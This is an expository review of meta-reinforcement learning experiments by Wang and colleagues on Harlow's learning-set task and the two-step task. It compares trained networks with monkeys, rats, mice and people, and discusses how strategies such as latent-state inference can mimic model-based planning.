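The resemblance between the monkeys' and networks' learning curves depends partly on how the researchers plotted them. The networks spent much of their early training learning to keep facing the screen, fixate on the cross and process photographs, and they scored nothing during this stage. The successful ones took a median of 3,413 episodes to get through it, and then another 4,875 (range 1,500 to 82,760) to go from just above chance to the maximum. Wang and colleagues therefore rescaled each network's progress over this second stage before averaging. This is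 a reasonable way to isolate how the networks acquired the rule, but it means the curves match in shape and not in the amount of experience. Harlow's monkeys needed a few hundred problems. The raw numbers are not a fair comparison of learning ability, though, because the monkeys could already see and had handled things all their lives, whereas the networks started with random connections.

The 36 networks that fell short had the same architecture, rewards and training settings as the others, so reward training can produce one-trial learning in this setting but does not reliably do so. It is unclear whether these networks had trouble learning the rule, since they could also have got stuck on the visual part of the task.

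Wang and colleagues were concerned that a network might solve the task with a simpler strategy than the intended one, which is to assign an unfamiliar picture the role of rewarded picture. To check, they trained the same kind of network on a variant in which the unrewarded picture changed on every trial. Performance was identical, with chance accuracy on the first trial and nearly perfect accuracy afterwards.

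The control rules out memorising the losing photograph and avoiding it, since that photograph never returns. But the rewarded photograph is now the only one that reappears, so a network could choose whichever picture it has seen before and ignore the rewards. Medin raised the same problem about the monkeys that learned to use the unchosen object. Because the researchers trained new networks on the variant, those networks could have learned this shortcut, so their success is weak evidence about how the original networks worked.

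A harder variant mentioned in Wang and colleagues' 2016 paper avoids this difficulty. One photograph appeared on every trial of an episode, always next to a new one, and was randomly assigned to be either the picture to choose or the picture to avoid. The network can't rely on familiarity alone, because the familiar photograph is as likely to be wrong as right. The same kind of network learned this task. To be right on the second trial every time, it also has to draw a conclusion about a photograph it did not choose. If it picks the new photograph first and gets −1, the recurring one must be the correct choice. Lockhart's monkeys did not draw conclusions of this kind.

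Monkeys also remember object pairs for longer than the networks do. A monkey that has learned a pair can still remember the right object the next day, and often for months. The simulations reset the network's activity at the end of each episode and froze its weights during the test, so a network shown the same two photographs in a later test episode would have to guess again. Remembering a particular pair for months after a modest amount of training requires something between the fast inner loop and the slow outer one, and the 2018 paper leaves open how the model would work alongside memory for specific episodes.

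The training histories of monkeys support the theory's emphasis on related but varying tasks. Riopelle gave one group 2,000 trials on six pairs of objects whose answers never changed, which did not improve their later performance on new pairs. Another group learned 216 problems made from only four objects, combined in every possible way so that each object was right as often as it was wrong. These monkeys performed excellently as soon as they were given new objects. The meta-RL account predicts this difference, because storing a value for each object works only when the answers are fixed. Variety among the objects probably helps too. In a later study, monkeys that saw only new pairs did better than monkeys that kept seeing some of the same pairs, even when the answers to the repeated pairs varied at random.

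### What the first choice gains

Medin calls the first trial of a problem purely "an information trial", because a monkey cannot get better at it however many problems it solves. The phrase fairly describes what the trial contributes to later choices, but it can be misread as describing the monkey's purpose. Harlow was more cautious in a 1944 paper, where he described an experienced monkey's first response as correct or incorrect by chance and made claims only about what the monkey did next.

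The rewards in the network version make the difference plain. On the first trial, each photograph is equally likely to be the good one, so the expected reward for choosing either is

½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0

Whichever photograph the network chooses first, it can learn which one is good, because a reward of 1 means it chose the good one and −1 means the other is good. It can then collect 1 on each remaining trial. The first choice averages 0, so the best possible average total is 0 + 5 = 5 over six trials, or 9 over the ten trials of the 2016 version, leaving out the small rewards for fixating on the cross.

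An agent that maximises its total reward over the episode has no reason to prefer either photograph at the start, so it picks either one. An agent that remembers past outcomes but maximises only the reward on the present trial also has no preference at the start, and on the second trial it chooses the photograph it knows is rewarded. The two agents make the same choices on all six trials and average the same total reward of 5. More trials or problems would not distinguish them, because information affects a choice only when the options differ in how much they reveal, and the two photographs reveal exactly the same thing.

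Not choosing is the only option that reveals nothing. In both versions, the network could, without penalty, take an action that kept its view in place. Waiting earns 0, which is also the expected reward of choosing. An agent that cares only about the present trial would therefore be indifferent between the two, so one might take the network's readiness to choose as a sign that it values what it will learn.

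The inference is weak because choosing has another benefit. A new trial, with another 0.2 reward for fixating on the cross, begins only after the network selects one of the two photographs. A network that could not remember outcomes would still average 0.2 per trial by choosing at random, and would earn nothing by waiting. Since the rewards for choosing and waiting are equal on the first trial, any small incentive to move on would be enough to produce the observed behaviour.

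Harlow's task can hardly show whether monkeys seek information, because the chance of food is enough to explain their first choice. If a piece of food counts as 1 and an empty well as 0, since it brings no punishment, lifting one of the objects yields 0.5 on average and sitting still yields nothing. A hungry monkey therefore has reason to lift an object even if there will never be a second trial, and it gives up no expected food to learn from the result.

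Shortening the task to two trials shows that the first choice has little to do with its difficulty. The two-trial version resembles delayed matching-to-sample, a standard memory test in which an animal sees a sample object, waits, and then picks the matching object from a pair, or in a variant, the one that does not match. In the Harlow problem, the outcome of the first trial determines which object is correct. If the first object gave food, the animal should choose it again, and if it gave nothing, the animal should choose the other one. Succeeding requires remembering one object and one outcome.

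The animal does not have to select the sample itself. In many of the experiments that Medin reviews, the experimenter presented a single object on the first trial, with or without food under it, and then let the monkey choose between two objects. Monkeys learned from these first trials, usually more when the well was empty than when it held food. So even if the monkeys' own first choice was a way of gathering information, they could learn without it. Wang and colleagues likewise say their version requires remembering an image and its reward over a fairly long interval, and give this as a reason for trying the stacked network.

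It is impressive that a network with frozen weights can remember an unfamiliar picture after one exposure and connect it with a reward. But this is the first and weakest kind of information-seeking described earlier, in which an agent learns from outcomes it would have encountered anyway.

### Putting a price on the information

With a small change to the task, the first choice would help show whether the agent is seeking information. Suppose a third object, which the agent already knows, is always present and always gives a reward of 0.5. The two unfamiliar objects still give 1 and −1. The agent can then take the sure reward and learn nothing, or give it up to find out which new object gives 1.

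With *n* trials left, taking the safe object every time earns 0.5*n*. Trying one of the unfamiliar objects earns 0 on average on the first trial and then 1 on each of the others, so exploring earns *n* − 1. Exploring is better when

n − 1 > 0.5n, that is, when n > 2

With one trial left, the safe object earns 0.5 and exploring earns 0. With two left, both plans earn 1. With six left, exploring earns 5 and the safe object earns 3. The agent that maximizes only the current trial's reward always takes the safe object, so it earns 3 over a six-trial episode and never discovers which of the other objects was good. The agent that plans for the whole episode explores on the first trial, so the two agents' choices now differ from the start.

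Varying the number of remaining trials, as in the Horizon Task, would also test whether the agent still explores when it can no longer use the information, as it might if it followed a fixed routine or preferred novelty.

Discounting changes the calculation. Let *g* be the weight of a reward that comes one trial later, relative to a reward now. The two plans are then worth

exploring: g + g² + … + g^(n−1)

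safe object: ½ (1 + g + g² + … + g^(n−1))

Exploring is better when the sum 1 + g + … + g^(n−1) is more than 2. For six trials, *g* must be above about 0.51. If *g* is lower, so that later rewards count for less, the safe object is the better choice at any point in the episode, and training on reward would teach a network to choose it.

The settings Wang and colleagues used in 2018 either come close to this limit or fall well short of it, depending on how the discount was applied. They discounted reward by a factor of 0.91 per step, and in the 2016 version a skilled network needed 20 to 30 steps to complete a trial. If the discount applied to every step, a reward one trial later counted for only 6 to 15% as much. But the network repeated each action for four steps, so the discount may have applied once per decision, which would make the weight roughly 49 to 62%. A network trained with these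 settings would learn to take the safe object if the discount applied to every step, but might or might not if it applied once per decision. The discount makes no difference in the original task, because the network gives up no reward to learn the answer. Even a network that gave little weight to the next trial's reward would learn to use the first outcome once the second trial began.

The safe object would also make the task harder to learn. Before a network learns to use the first outcome, the unfamiliar objects earn it 0 on every trial while the safe one earns 0.5. The outer loop would therefore push it toward the safe object before it had learned the skill that makes exploring worthwhile. To get past this stage, the network would have to keep trying the other objects often enough to discover that their outcomes are useful, which the entropy term in the objective is meant to encourage.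 Harlow's original task doesn't have this problem, because the network receives the information whichever object it chooses.

In the eleven-armed bandit, networks learned to pull the informative arm first, even though this meant giving up immediate reward. But Wang and colleagues kept that arm in the same position in every episode, so a network could have learned to pull it first as a fixed routine.

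## What does the two-step task measure, and how did the networks behave on it?

In Harlow's task, a choice leads directly to its outcome, so an animal can master the task without predicting any intermediate step. In the two-step task, a first choice usually leads to one of two intermediate places and sometimes to the other, and the chance of reward depends on the place. This lets researchers see whether a player credits a reward to its first choice or to the place where it received the reward.

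Daw, Gershman and colleagues introduced the task in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), testing 17 adults who each played 201 trials in a brain scanner. On every trial, a participant first chose between two options. Each option led to its own coloured screen 70% of the time (the common transition) and to the other option's screen 30% of the time (the rare transition). The participant then chose between two more options on that screen and received either money or nothing. Each of the four options across the two screens had its own chance of paying, which drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so participants had to keep learning. The transition probabilities never changed. Participants knew this, and knew that each first option led mainly to one screen, but they had to find out which.

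### One reward after a rare transition

Suppose the first choice is between A, which usually leads to a red place, and B, which usually leads to a blue one. A player chooses A, lands in the blue place by a rare transition and gets a reward. To keep the arithmetic short, this example leaves out the second choice and gives each place a single value. All values start at 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.5.

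A model-free learner credits the reward to the choice that came before it. The value of A rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75, while B stays at 0.5, so the learner tends to choose A again.

A model-based learner credits the reward to the blue place, whose value rises to 0.75 while red stays at 0.5. It then works out what each first option is worth:

A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

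B is now the better option because it usually leads to blue, so the model-based learner tends to switch away from A, even though A was just rewarded. If the blue place had given no reward, its value would have fallen to 0.25, and by the same calculation A would be worth 0.425 and B 0.325. The model-based learner would then stay with A, while the model-free learner, whose value for A would have dropped to 0.25, would switch.

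After a common transition the two learners agree:

| After choosing A | Model-free values (A, B) | Next choice | Model-based values (A, B) | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 0.75, 0.5 | A | 0.675, 0.575 | A |
| Common transition, no reward | 0.25, 0.5 | B | 0.325, 0.425 | B |
| Rare transition, reward | 0.75, 0.5 | A | 0.575, 0.675 | B |
| Rare transition, no reward | 0.25, 0.5 | B | 0.425, 0.325 | A |

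Real players choose with some randomness, so researchers measure the stay probability, which is how often a player repeats the first choice of one trial on the next. They calculate it separately for the four cases in the table. A model-free player has a higher stay probability after a reward, whichever transition preceded it. For a model-based player, reward raises the stay probability after common transitions and lowers it after rare ones. In statistical terms, the first pattern is a main effect of reward and the second is an interaction between reward and transition.

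### What people do

The participants in Daw and colleagues' experiment showed both patterns. Reward made them more likely to repeat a first choice, but less so after a rare transition. Individually, 14 of the 17 showed the reward effect, ten showed the interaction between reward and transition type, and seven showed both. The researchers then fitted a model that combined the values from the two kinds of learning. The median weight was 61% on the model-free values and 39% on the model-based ones.

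Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine, usually follows reward prediction errors, which should be model-free according to the standard theory. In the scans, however, it reflected a mixture of model-free and model-based errors, and the model-based share was larger in people whose choices were more model-based. The scanner measures blood oxygen, which cortical input and local activity also affect, so the result does not establish that dopamine itself carries the model-based part. Daw and colleagues suggested that predictions from a model might help train the model-free system, which would then store the results of planning and use them later without planning again.

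Some groups of people do not show the interaction. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025) reports no sign of model-based planning on the two-step task in patients with prefrontal damage or in the comparison groups without it, although all the groups chose the better first option more often than chance. The patients planned worse than the comparison groups in a more complex game, so the absence of the interaction on the two-step task is poor evidence that someone cannot plan.

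### Why planning hardly paid in the original task

*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) simulated players who ranged from fully model-free to fully model-based, with many combinations of learning rate and randomness. On the original two-step task, players who relied more on planning collected no more reward, even though planning assigns credit more sensibly than model-free learning. The results were much the same on two later variants of the task.

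Kool and colleagues traced this to five features of the design. The chances of reward lay between 25% and 75%, so two options differed by only about 17 percentage points on average. Those chances drifted slowly enough for a model-free learner to keep up. Rare transitions sent a planner to the wrong place 30% of the time. With two options at each place, both places were likely to have a decent one, so the first choice mattered less. Finally, a single win or loss is weak evidence of whether an option is rewarded 60% or 40% of the time.

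Choosing the right first option adds little reward. It raises the chance of reaching the better place from 30% to 70%, so if the places' expected rewards differ by one sixth, it is worth 0.4 × 1/6, or about 0.07 of a reward per trial. A model-free learner will often choose the right option anyway. People relied more on planning in a new version of the task by Kool and colleagues, which corrected all five features.

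Kool and colleagues point out that the original task can still measure how a person divides effort between the two strategies. But it would be a poor task for training a network on reward, because such training strengthens a strategy only to the extent that it earns more reward.

### The version for rats

In 2017 Kevin Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody published a simpler version for rats, without the second choice. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (Miller, Botvinick and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure in detail. A rat pokes its nose into a central port to start a trial, then chooses one of two side ports. One choice opens a left outcome port 80% of the time and a right one 20%, and the other choice does the opposite. A sound and then a light indicate which outcome port is open, and the rat has to go there. One outcome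 port gives water on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swap at unpredictable times. After a swap, the rats switched to the better choice within several trials.

Stay probabilities use only the last trial, although a rat's choice depends on more than that. A rat that has just chosen the left port probably did so because several earlier outcomes favoured it, and those outcomes also make it likely to choose left again. Miller and colleagues therefore used a regression on several past trials. It gives a separate weight to each of the four cases in the table above, at each distance into the past. A positive weight means that the rat tends to repeat a choice that led to that case, and a negative weight means that it tends to switch. A planning index then combines the weights:

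planning index = (common, rewarded) + (rare, unrewarded) − (common, unrewarded) − (rare, rewarded)

All 19 rats had a large positive index. They also tended to repeat their choices, whatever the outcome. Adding a model-free learner to the model of their behaviour did not improve its fit, so the rats, unlike Daw's participants, showed no meaningful contribution from model-free learning.

The review *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry* reports that the researchers who adapted the task for rats suggested the animals' much longer practice could explain the difference. This would be odd if the index measured goal-directed control in the older sense used in devaluation experiments, where long practice tends to make behaviour habitual.

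### The networks' choices

The DeepMind group used two versions of the task, both without a second choice. The versions in the three rows below the first in this table are much easier to learn from than the original. The last column gives the difference in expected reward per trial between the better and worse first choice, for a player that knows which place gives more reward. For the original task, it assumes the average gap of one sixth.

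| Version | Transitions | Chance of reward at the two places | How it changes | Gain from the better first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2011 | 70% / 30% | Four options, each 25–75% | Drifts slowly | about 0.07 |
| Rats | 80% / 20% | 80% and 20% | Swaps at unpredictable times | 0.36 |
| Networks, 2016 | 75% / 25% | 90% and 10% | Fixed for a ten-trial episode | 0.40 |
| Networks, 2018 | 80% / 20% | 90% and 10% | 2.5% chance of a swap on each trial | 0.48 |

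In the 2016 experiment, a program randomly chose at the start of each episode which place would give more reward. The transition probabilities were the same in every episode. Besides its last action and reward, the network received its current location as input. After training with the actor-critic algorithm, its stay probabilities matched the model-based pattern, with no sign of a separate reward effect. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input, performance fell to chance.

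The 2018 experiment followed the rat version closely. Wang and colleagues trained eight networks, differing only in random seed, for 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each. Each network therefore trained on a million trials, whereas Daw's participants each played 201. The researchers then froze the weights and ran 300 more episodes. A swap came every 40 trials on average, so a network had to notice changes within an episode as well as find the better place at the start. Again the choices were purely model-based. The regression on the previous five trials also produced a pattern like the rats', in which each kind of outcome shifted the next choice in the direction that planning predicts.

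It is fairly easy to see why reward training led there. Suppose a network has no idea which place pays more, chooses A, lands in the blue place by a rare transition and gets a reward. By Bayes' rule, the probability that blue is the better place is now 90%. The chance of reward on a visit to blue is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and on a visit to red it is 0.18. Ignoring the small chance of a swap, the first choices are worth

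A: 0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.82 ≈ 0.31

B: 0.2 × 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.82 ≈ 0.69

After this history, a network that repeats A gets a reward less than half as often as one that switches, so the outer loop made switching more likely.

Over a whole episode, planning has a smaller but still substantial advantage. If the better place stays the same, a player that always aims for the place the last outcome favoured gets about 0.69 rewards per trial. A player that repeats its first-step choice after every reward and switches after every failure gets about 0.62, and random choice gets 0.5. Over 100 trials, the first player gets about eight more rewards than the second.

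Within an episode, the networks only had to find out which second-stage state gave more reward. They could store in their weights the fact that A usually leads to red, because this was true in every episode. A person or a rat also learns the transitions once and then relies on them, but a task in which the transitions changed between episodes would have been much harder for the networks.

The networks' choices on this task are also weak evidence about information-seeking, for a reason similar to the problem with Harlow's task. One place gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, so a reward in the red place is exactly as good evidence for red as no reward in the blue place. A network learns the same amount whichever place it visits, so it never has to give up reward to learn more. Daw's original version gave players a reason to explore, because its four options changed independently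 and a player learned about an option only by choosing it. The simplification that made planning worth learning removed that reason.

### The networks' prediction errors

Wang and colleagues took a second comparison from Daw's brain scans. A network estimates value at every step, and its reward prediction errors can be calculated from those estimates. These errors can then be compared with those a model-free or a model-based algorithm would make on the same trials.

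The two algorithms produce different prediction errors because they assign different values to the same choice. In the worked example, after a reward that followed a rare transition, A had a value of 0.75 under the model-free algorithm and 0.575 under the model-based one. If the player chooses A again and reaches the red place, which has a value of 0.5 under both, the model-free prediction error on arrival is −0.25 and the model-based error is −0.075.

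For the model-based comparison, Wang and colleagues used a planner that knew the structure of the task. It kept a running probability, *p*, that the first of the two places was the better one, updated it after each outcome, and expected a reward there of

p × 0.9 + (1 − p) × 0.1

For the model-free comparison, they used a standard algorithm that updates the value of a first choice using the value of the place it led to. They gave both algorithms the trials that one of the eight networks had played in 30 test episodes.

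The model-based algorithm's errors accounted for 89% of the variation in the network's errors (r² = 0.89). They partly overlap with the model-free algorithm's errors, so Wang and colleagues removed from the model-free errors everything the model-based ones could predict. What remained accounted for almost none of the variation in the network's errors (r² = 0.00000058).

The result is clear, although it comes from a single network (the researchers report very similar patterns in others). The network's expectations took account of both where a choice leads and which place is currently more likely to give a reward. The result is weaker evidence about how the network computes those expectations. The best possible value estimate on this task uses the transitions and a belief about which place is better, so any network that learned to predict reward well would resemble the reference planner, whatever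 it computes inside. The near-zero figure rules out only the particular model-free algorithm that the researchers chose, and other model-free methods could behave differently.

The networks match only part of the human data. Daw's participants mixed model-free and model-based choices, and the signal in their striatum reflected both kinds of prediction error. The networks showed only the model-based pattern in their choices and prediction errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this difference and list the evidence for two coexisting systems among the issues their theory leaves open.

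### From model-free training to model-based behaviour

Although the training algorithm was model-free, the trained networks made the choices that neuroscientists treat as a sign of model-based control. Wang and colleagues infer that the prefrontal cortex's ability to do model-based learning might arise from model-free training by dopamine. They therefore predict that disrupting brief dopamine signals while an animal is first learning such a task should interfere with how model-based control develops.

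The inference about training is sound if "model-based" describes the pattern of choices, but it is less certain that the networks choose by looking ahead. In 2016 Wang and colleagues noted that a model-free system can produce the same pattern if it represents the situation suitably, and they suspected their own network worked this way. By 2018 they were more confident that the network was model-based, and argued that the regression on several past trials ruled out one such alternative.

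Later in 2018, Ritter, Wang and others from the same group gave the networks a longer memory in *Been There, Done That*. They added a store that saved the network's internal state with a cue before each reset, and restored that state when a similar cue appeared. They tested it on a version of the two-step task in which some trials began with a cue from an earlier trial. If the network reached the same place as on the earlier trial, it was certain to receive the same reward.

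The network with the store collected more reward than the one without it. Ritter and colleagues fitted a model to its choices and found that on cued trials it used the remembered outcome in a model-based way. If the remembered place had given a reward, the network chose the option that usually led there. It also learned from recent trials in both model-based and model-free ways, and people had shown the same combination on a similar task. Meta-RL does not by itself lead to the purely model-based choices of the eight earlier networks, since a related network trained on a different version of the task learned a mixture of model-based and model-free behavior.

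## Does model-based behaviour on the two-step task show planning?

In 2015, Akam and colleagues simulated several kinds of agent on the two-step task. Three of them never predicted where a choice would lead, yet their choices looked like planning under at least one common analysis. If DeepMind's trained networks work like one of these three, model-free training has taught the networks a good strategy for this task without teaching them to plan.

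Most of the simulations used a reduced version of the task with the same probabilities as the rats' version (80% and 20% for both transitions and rewards), except that the two places swap reward probabilities every 50 trials. As before, A usually leads to a red place and B to a blue one.

Akam and colleagues tuned each agent to maximize reward. On Daw's original task, the planner got 0.557 rewards per trial and a simple model-free learner got 0.558. On the reduced task, the planner got 0.649 and the model-free learner 0.594. Animals tend to abandon complicated strategies that earn little extra reward, so a version of the task for animals needs a gap like this. But the changes that create the gap also make it easier for other strategies to look like planning.

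### A bias in the stay probabilities

A model-free learner's stay probabilities should depend on reward alone, but on the reduced task they also showed an interaction between reward and transition, which is usually taken as a sign of planning.

The interaction comes from what the learner already preferred before the trial. Suppose red is currently the better place, so A is the correct choice. After choosing A, the chance of a common transition and a reward is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the chance of a rare transition and no reward is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A planner tends to stay after either of these cases, which together follow 80% of correct choices but only 20% of incorrect ones. They are therefore a fairly good sign that the learner has just chosen correctly. When a model-free learner chooses correctly, it usually already values that option well above the other, and a single outcome seldom overturns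 such a preference. So it tends to stay after these two cases because of what it learned on earlier trials.

Akam and colleagues confirmed that a correction from earlier work removes the bias by adding a term to the regression for the tendency to repeat correct choices. With this term, the interaction disappeared for the model-free learner and remained for the planner, though about a third smaller. When the chances of reward drifted instead of swapping, the term also had to reflect how much those chances currently differed between the two places.

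On the original task the bias is tiny, because transitions and rewards are noisy, and Akam and colleagues don't think it affects the published results on people. It could be larger on the task Wang and colleagues gave their networks in 2018, where one place gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. On that task, the two cases follow 90% of correct choices and 10% of incorrect ones. A plot of the networks' stay probabilities is therefore weak evidence by itself.

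### Using the last reward as a cue

A player can also treat the outcome of one trial as a signal for the next. The player that Akam and colleagues call "reward-as-cue" distinguishes four situations, according to which place it visited on the previous trial and whether it got a reward there. It learns separate values for A and B in each situation by ordinary model-free learning, and ends up with four rules:

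- after a reward in red, choose A
- after no reward in red, choose B
- after a reward in blue, choose B
- after no reward in blue, choose A

These rules work whichever place is currently better, so the player has nothing to relearn when the places swap. Akam and colleagues describe the strategy as a stimulus-response habit that needs very little working memory. It produces a strong interaction between reward and transition. Correcting for the tendency to repeat correct choices does not remove this interaction, because the player responds to the combination of place and reward.

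The strategy also yields a fairly high reward. On the reduced task, the last outcome indicates the better place 80% of the time, which gives about 0.61 rewards per trial, ignoring the swaps. In the simulations, it outperformed the model-free learners. On the 2018 version, it yields about 0.69 rewards per trial, compared with 0.74 for a player that always knew which place was better.

A regression on several past trials reveals this strategy, because only the most recent trial influences the reward-as-cue player's choices, whereas an outcome's influence on a planner's choices fades gradually over the following trials.

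### Inferring which place is better

The player that most closely resembles a planner keeps a belief about the task's latent state, which here is whether red or blue is currently the better place. It updates this belief after every outcome and follows a fixed rule, choosing A if red is probably better and B if blue is. Akam and colleagues call this the "latent-state" strategy.

The numbers from the 2018 task show how it works. Suppose the player starts with a belief of 0.5 that red is better, visits red and gets a reward. Red gives a reward 90% of the time if it is the better place and 10% of the time if it isn't, so by Bayes' rule the belief becomes

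0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Before the next trial there is a 2.5% chance that the places swap, which lowers the belief slightly:

0.9 × 0.975 + 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.88

The belief is above 0.5, so the player chooses A. This calculation doesn't depend on how the player reached red, and the player never considers where A leads.

A planner with the same belief would go further. It would expect 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1 ≈ 0.80 rewards from a visit to red and 0.20 from a visit to blue, and would then value the two options by where they lead:

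A: 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.20 ≈ 0.68

B: 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.20 ≈ 0.32

It also chooses A. The agreement holds after any sequence of outcomes. If *p* is the belief that red is better, the planner's value for A minus its value for B is

0.6 × 0.8 × (2p − 1) = 0.48 (2p − 1)

The 0.6 is the difference between the common and rare transition probabilities, and the 0.8 is the difference between the two places' chances of reward. Neither changes in this task, so A is the better option exactly when *p* is above 0.5. Looking ahead just multiplies the belief by a constant, so the fixed rule gives the same answer without looking ahead.

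In the simulations, the latent-state agent and the planner earned about the same reward, with no significant difference. So on this task, once a network can infer the latent state, training it on reward does not push it to plan ahead.

### How model fitting separates the two

Akam and colleagues could nevertheless tell their planner from their latent-state player. They fitted models of all the strategies to each player's choices and compared how probable each model made those choices. In each case, the model of the player's own strategy explained the choices best.

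This worked because their planner stores a separate value for each place and has no belief about which one is better. A reward in red raises the planner's value for red and leaves its value for blue unchanged, whereas for the latent-state player the reward is also evidence against blue. The table shows both players, and a planner that uses the belief about which place is better, over three visits to red. The planner with stored values has a learning rate of 0.5, as in the simulations, and starts with both place values at 0.5.

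| Latest outcome in red | Belief that red is better | Latent-state rule | Planner using the belief (A, B) | Planner with stored place values (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.88 | A | 0.68, 0.32 | 0.70, 0.55 |
| Reward | 0.96 | A | 0.72, 0.28 | 0.80, 0.58 |
| No reward | 0.72 | A | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.45, 0.49 |

After the third visit, the planner with stored values prefers B, because one failure has halved its value for red. The other two players still prefer A. So the fitting can detect how a player learns about the places but not whether it looks ahead, since the two players that use the belief agree on every row and only one of them looks ahead.

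The next table summarises which analyses distinguish each strategy from planning on the reduced task.

| Strategy | Stay probabilities | Stay probabilities, corrected | Regression on several past trials | Model fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model-free learning | Looks like planning | Distinguished | Distinguished | Distinguished |
| Reward-as-cue | Looks like planning | Looks like planning | Distinguished | Distinguished |
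| Latent-state | Looks like planning | Looks like planning | Looks like planning | Distinguished from a planner with stored place values |

Even where model fitting succeeded on simulated data, it may not work on real data. Each simulated player made 100,000 choices, and the differences between the latent-state model and the planner were still small. Akam and colleagues point out that experiments usually have far fewer trials, that no model will match a real subject exactly, and that a subject may mix several strategies.

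Akam and colleagues doubt that these strategies explain most of the results on people. Participants play few trials, and researchers explain the structure to them beforehand, which encourages planning. They would need to see many swaps to learn the link between where rewards occur and which option is better. Long practice may change this. A demanding second task normally disrupts people's model-based choices, but it no longer does after substantial extra training on the two-step task. Akam and colleagues suggest that these people may have replaced planning with inference plus a fixed rule. The 2018 networks went through about 25,000 swaps in training, and no one explained the task to them.

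### What the networks learned

In 2016, Wang and colleagues suspected that their network worked without planning, but thought that more varied training could produce something closer to planning. As evidence, they cited recurrent networks that other researchers had trained on random mazes. Those networks came to approximate dynamic programming, which works out the value of each position from the values of the positions it leads to. Wang and colleagues expected meta-RL to produce procedures in a "grey area" between model-free and model-based learning.

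The regression that made the researchers more confident in 2018 rules out the reward-as-cue strategy and simple model-free learning, because the influence of past outcomes on the networks' choices faded gradually. But Akam and colleagues had already shown that this influence fades in the same way under the latent-state strategy.

Comparing prediction errors doesn't distinguish a planner from a latent-state player either. Wang and colleagues had replaced the learned values in Daw's planner with a belief about which place was better, so a latent-state player that also predicted its own reward would make the same prediction errors as their reference planner. Another simulation in the 2018 paper, of the monkey experiment in which two targets swapped roles, shows a latent state directly in a network's activity. At the start of each trial, the activity fell into one of two clusters depending on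 which target was currently rewarded, and it moved to the other cluster as soon as an outcome revealed a swap.

Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained recurrent networks on a two-step task and fitted four families of model to the networks' choice probabilities: model-free, reward-as-cue, model-based and latent-state. The model-based and latent-state families fitted best overall, but in a trial-by-trial comparison only the latent-state model's choice probabilities were consistent with the networks'. Longer training brought the networks closer to the latent-state strategy.

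Ji-An and Mattar also found that the networks' activity fell into four groups, according to which place the network had just visited and whether it got a reward there. The reward-as-cue player distinguishes the same four situations. Within each group, the points for individual trials formed a curve, and a trial's position along the curve roughly matched how likely the network was to choose each option. The activity thus held both the latest outcome and a graded summary of the evidence so far. They call this combination an augmented latent-state representation.

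*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) later reached a similar conclusion by another method. It measures a player's preference as the log odds of choosing one option over the other, and plots how much each outcome changes this preference against the preference beforehand. For an exact Bayesian learner on this task, each kind of outcome produces a single curve, because the learner's belief contains everything it knows. The plot for a meta-RL network resembled the Bayesian learner's, not those of the model-based learners fitted to the network.

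The network differed from the Bayesian learner in one small way. For a given preference, the same outcome could change the network's preference by slightly different amounts, depending on the earlier sequence of events, so the plot showed bundles of parallel curves where the Bayesian learner has single ones. Mikulik and colleagues' networks also seemed to keep details of the past that a belief would not include. Earlier in training, the network's representations did not resemble any known model.

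These two studies make it likely that the networks infer which place is better. This is an advance on the stay probabilities, but it is weaker evidence about planning than it may seem. In the 2025 paper, the model-based learners carry values from one trial to the next, while the Bayesian ones carry a belief. A planner that calculated each option's value from its belief would therefore count as Bayesian in this comparison, and on this task it would make the same choices as the latent-state player.

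Ji-An and colleagues (2025) fitted recurrent networks of one to four units to the choices of individual animals, including four of Miller's rats, to find out how the animals' preferences changed. In the rats, a reward after a rare transition pushed the preference towards indifference between the two options. A planner or a latent-state player would come to favour the option that usually leads to the rewarded place. The meta-RL network's preferences also changed differently from the animals'. So although the regression shows much the same pattern for rats and meta-RL networks, they seem to learn differently from trial to trial.

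### Reversing the transitions

In 2015, Akam and colleagues suggested three ways to deal with the problem. Researchers could train subjects less, though this would leave them with less data. They could record brain activity, since behaviour may not be enough to identify the strategy. Or they could sometimes reverse the transitions, so that A led mainly to blue and B to red.

The fixed rule fails when the transitions reverse. A reward in red favours A while A usually leads to red, but favours B after a reversal. Over a long session, the place where a reward occurs no longer indicates which option is better unless the player also tracks where the options currently lead. A planner that keeps updating its estimate of the transitions can handle these reversals easily.

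Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021), in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, gave such a task to 17 mice. The mice chose between a top and a bottom port, which led to a left or a right port that could deliver water. Both the transitions and the chances of reward changed in blocks averaging about 64 trials. The data covered about 230,000 trials, from the 22nd day of training onwards. By the end of a block in which one option was better, the mice chose it 68% of the time. They behaved very differently on a version with fixed transitions, which suggests that the two versions draw on different strategies.

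Planning also affects choices differently when transitions can reverse. A planner picks the option it expects to lead to the better place. A common transition confirms this expectation, so the planner becomes more likely to repeat the choice whether or not it got a reward, and the interaction between reward and transition gets weaker. The mice repeated choices more after common transitions, as a simulated planner did, while a simulated model-free learner showed little of this effect. But the interaction between reward and transition on the last trial had no measurable effect on the mice's next choice, which was closer to the model-free learner's behaviour. The model that fitted best combined model-based and model-free learning with several other features, such as forgetting the values of options the mouse hadn't chosen.

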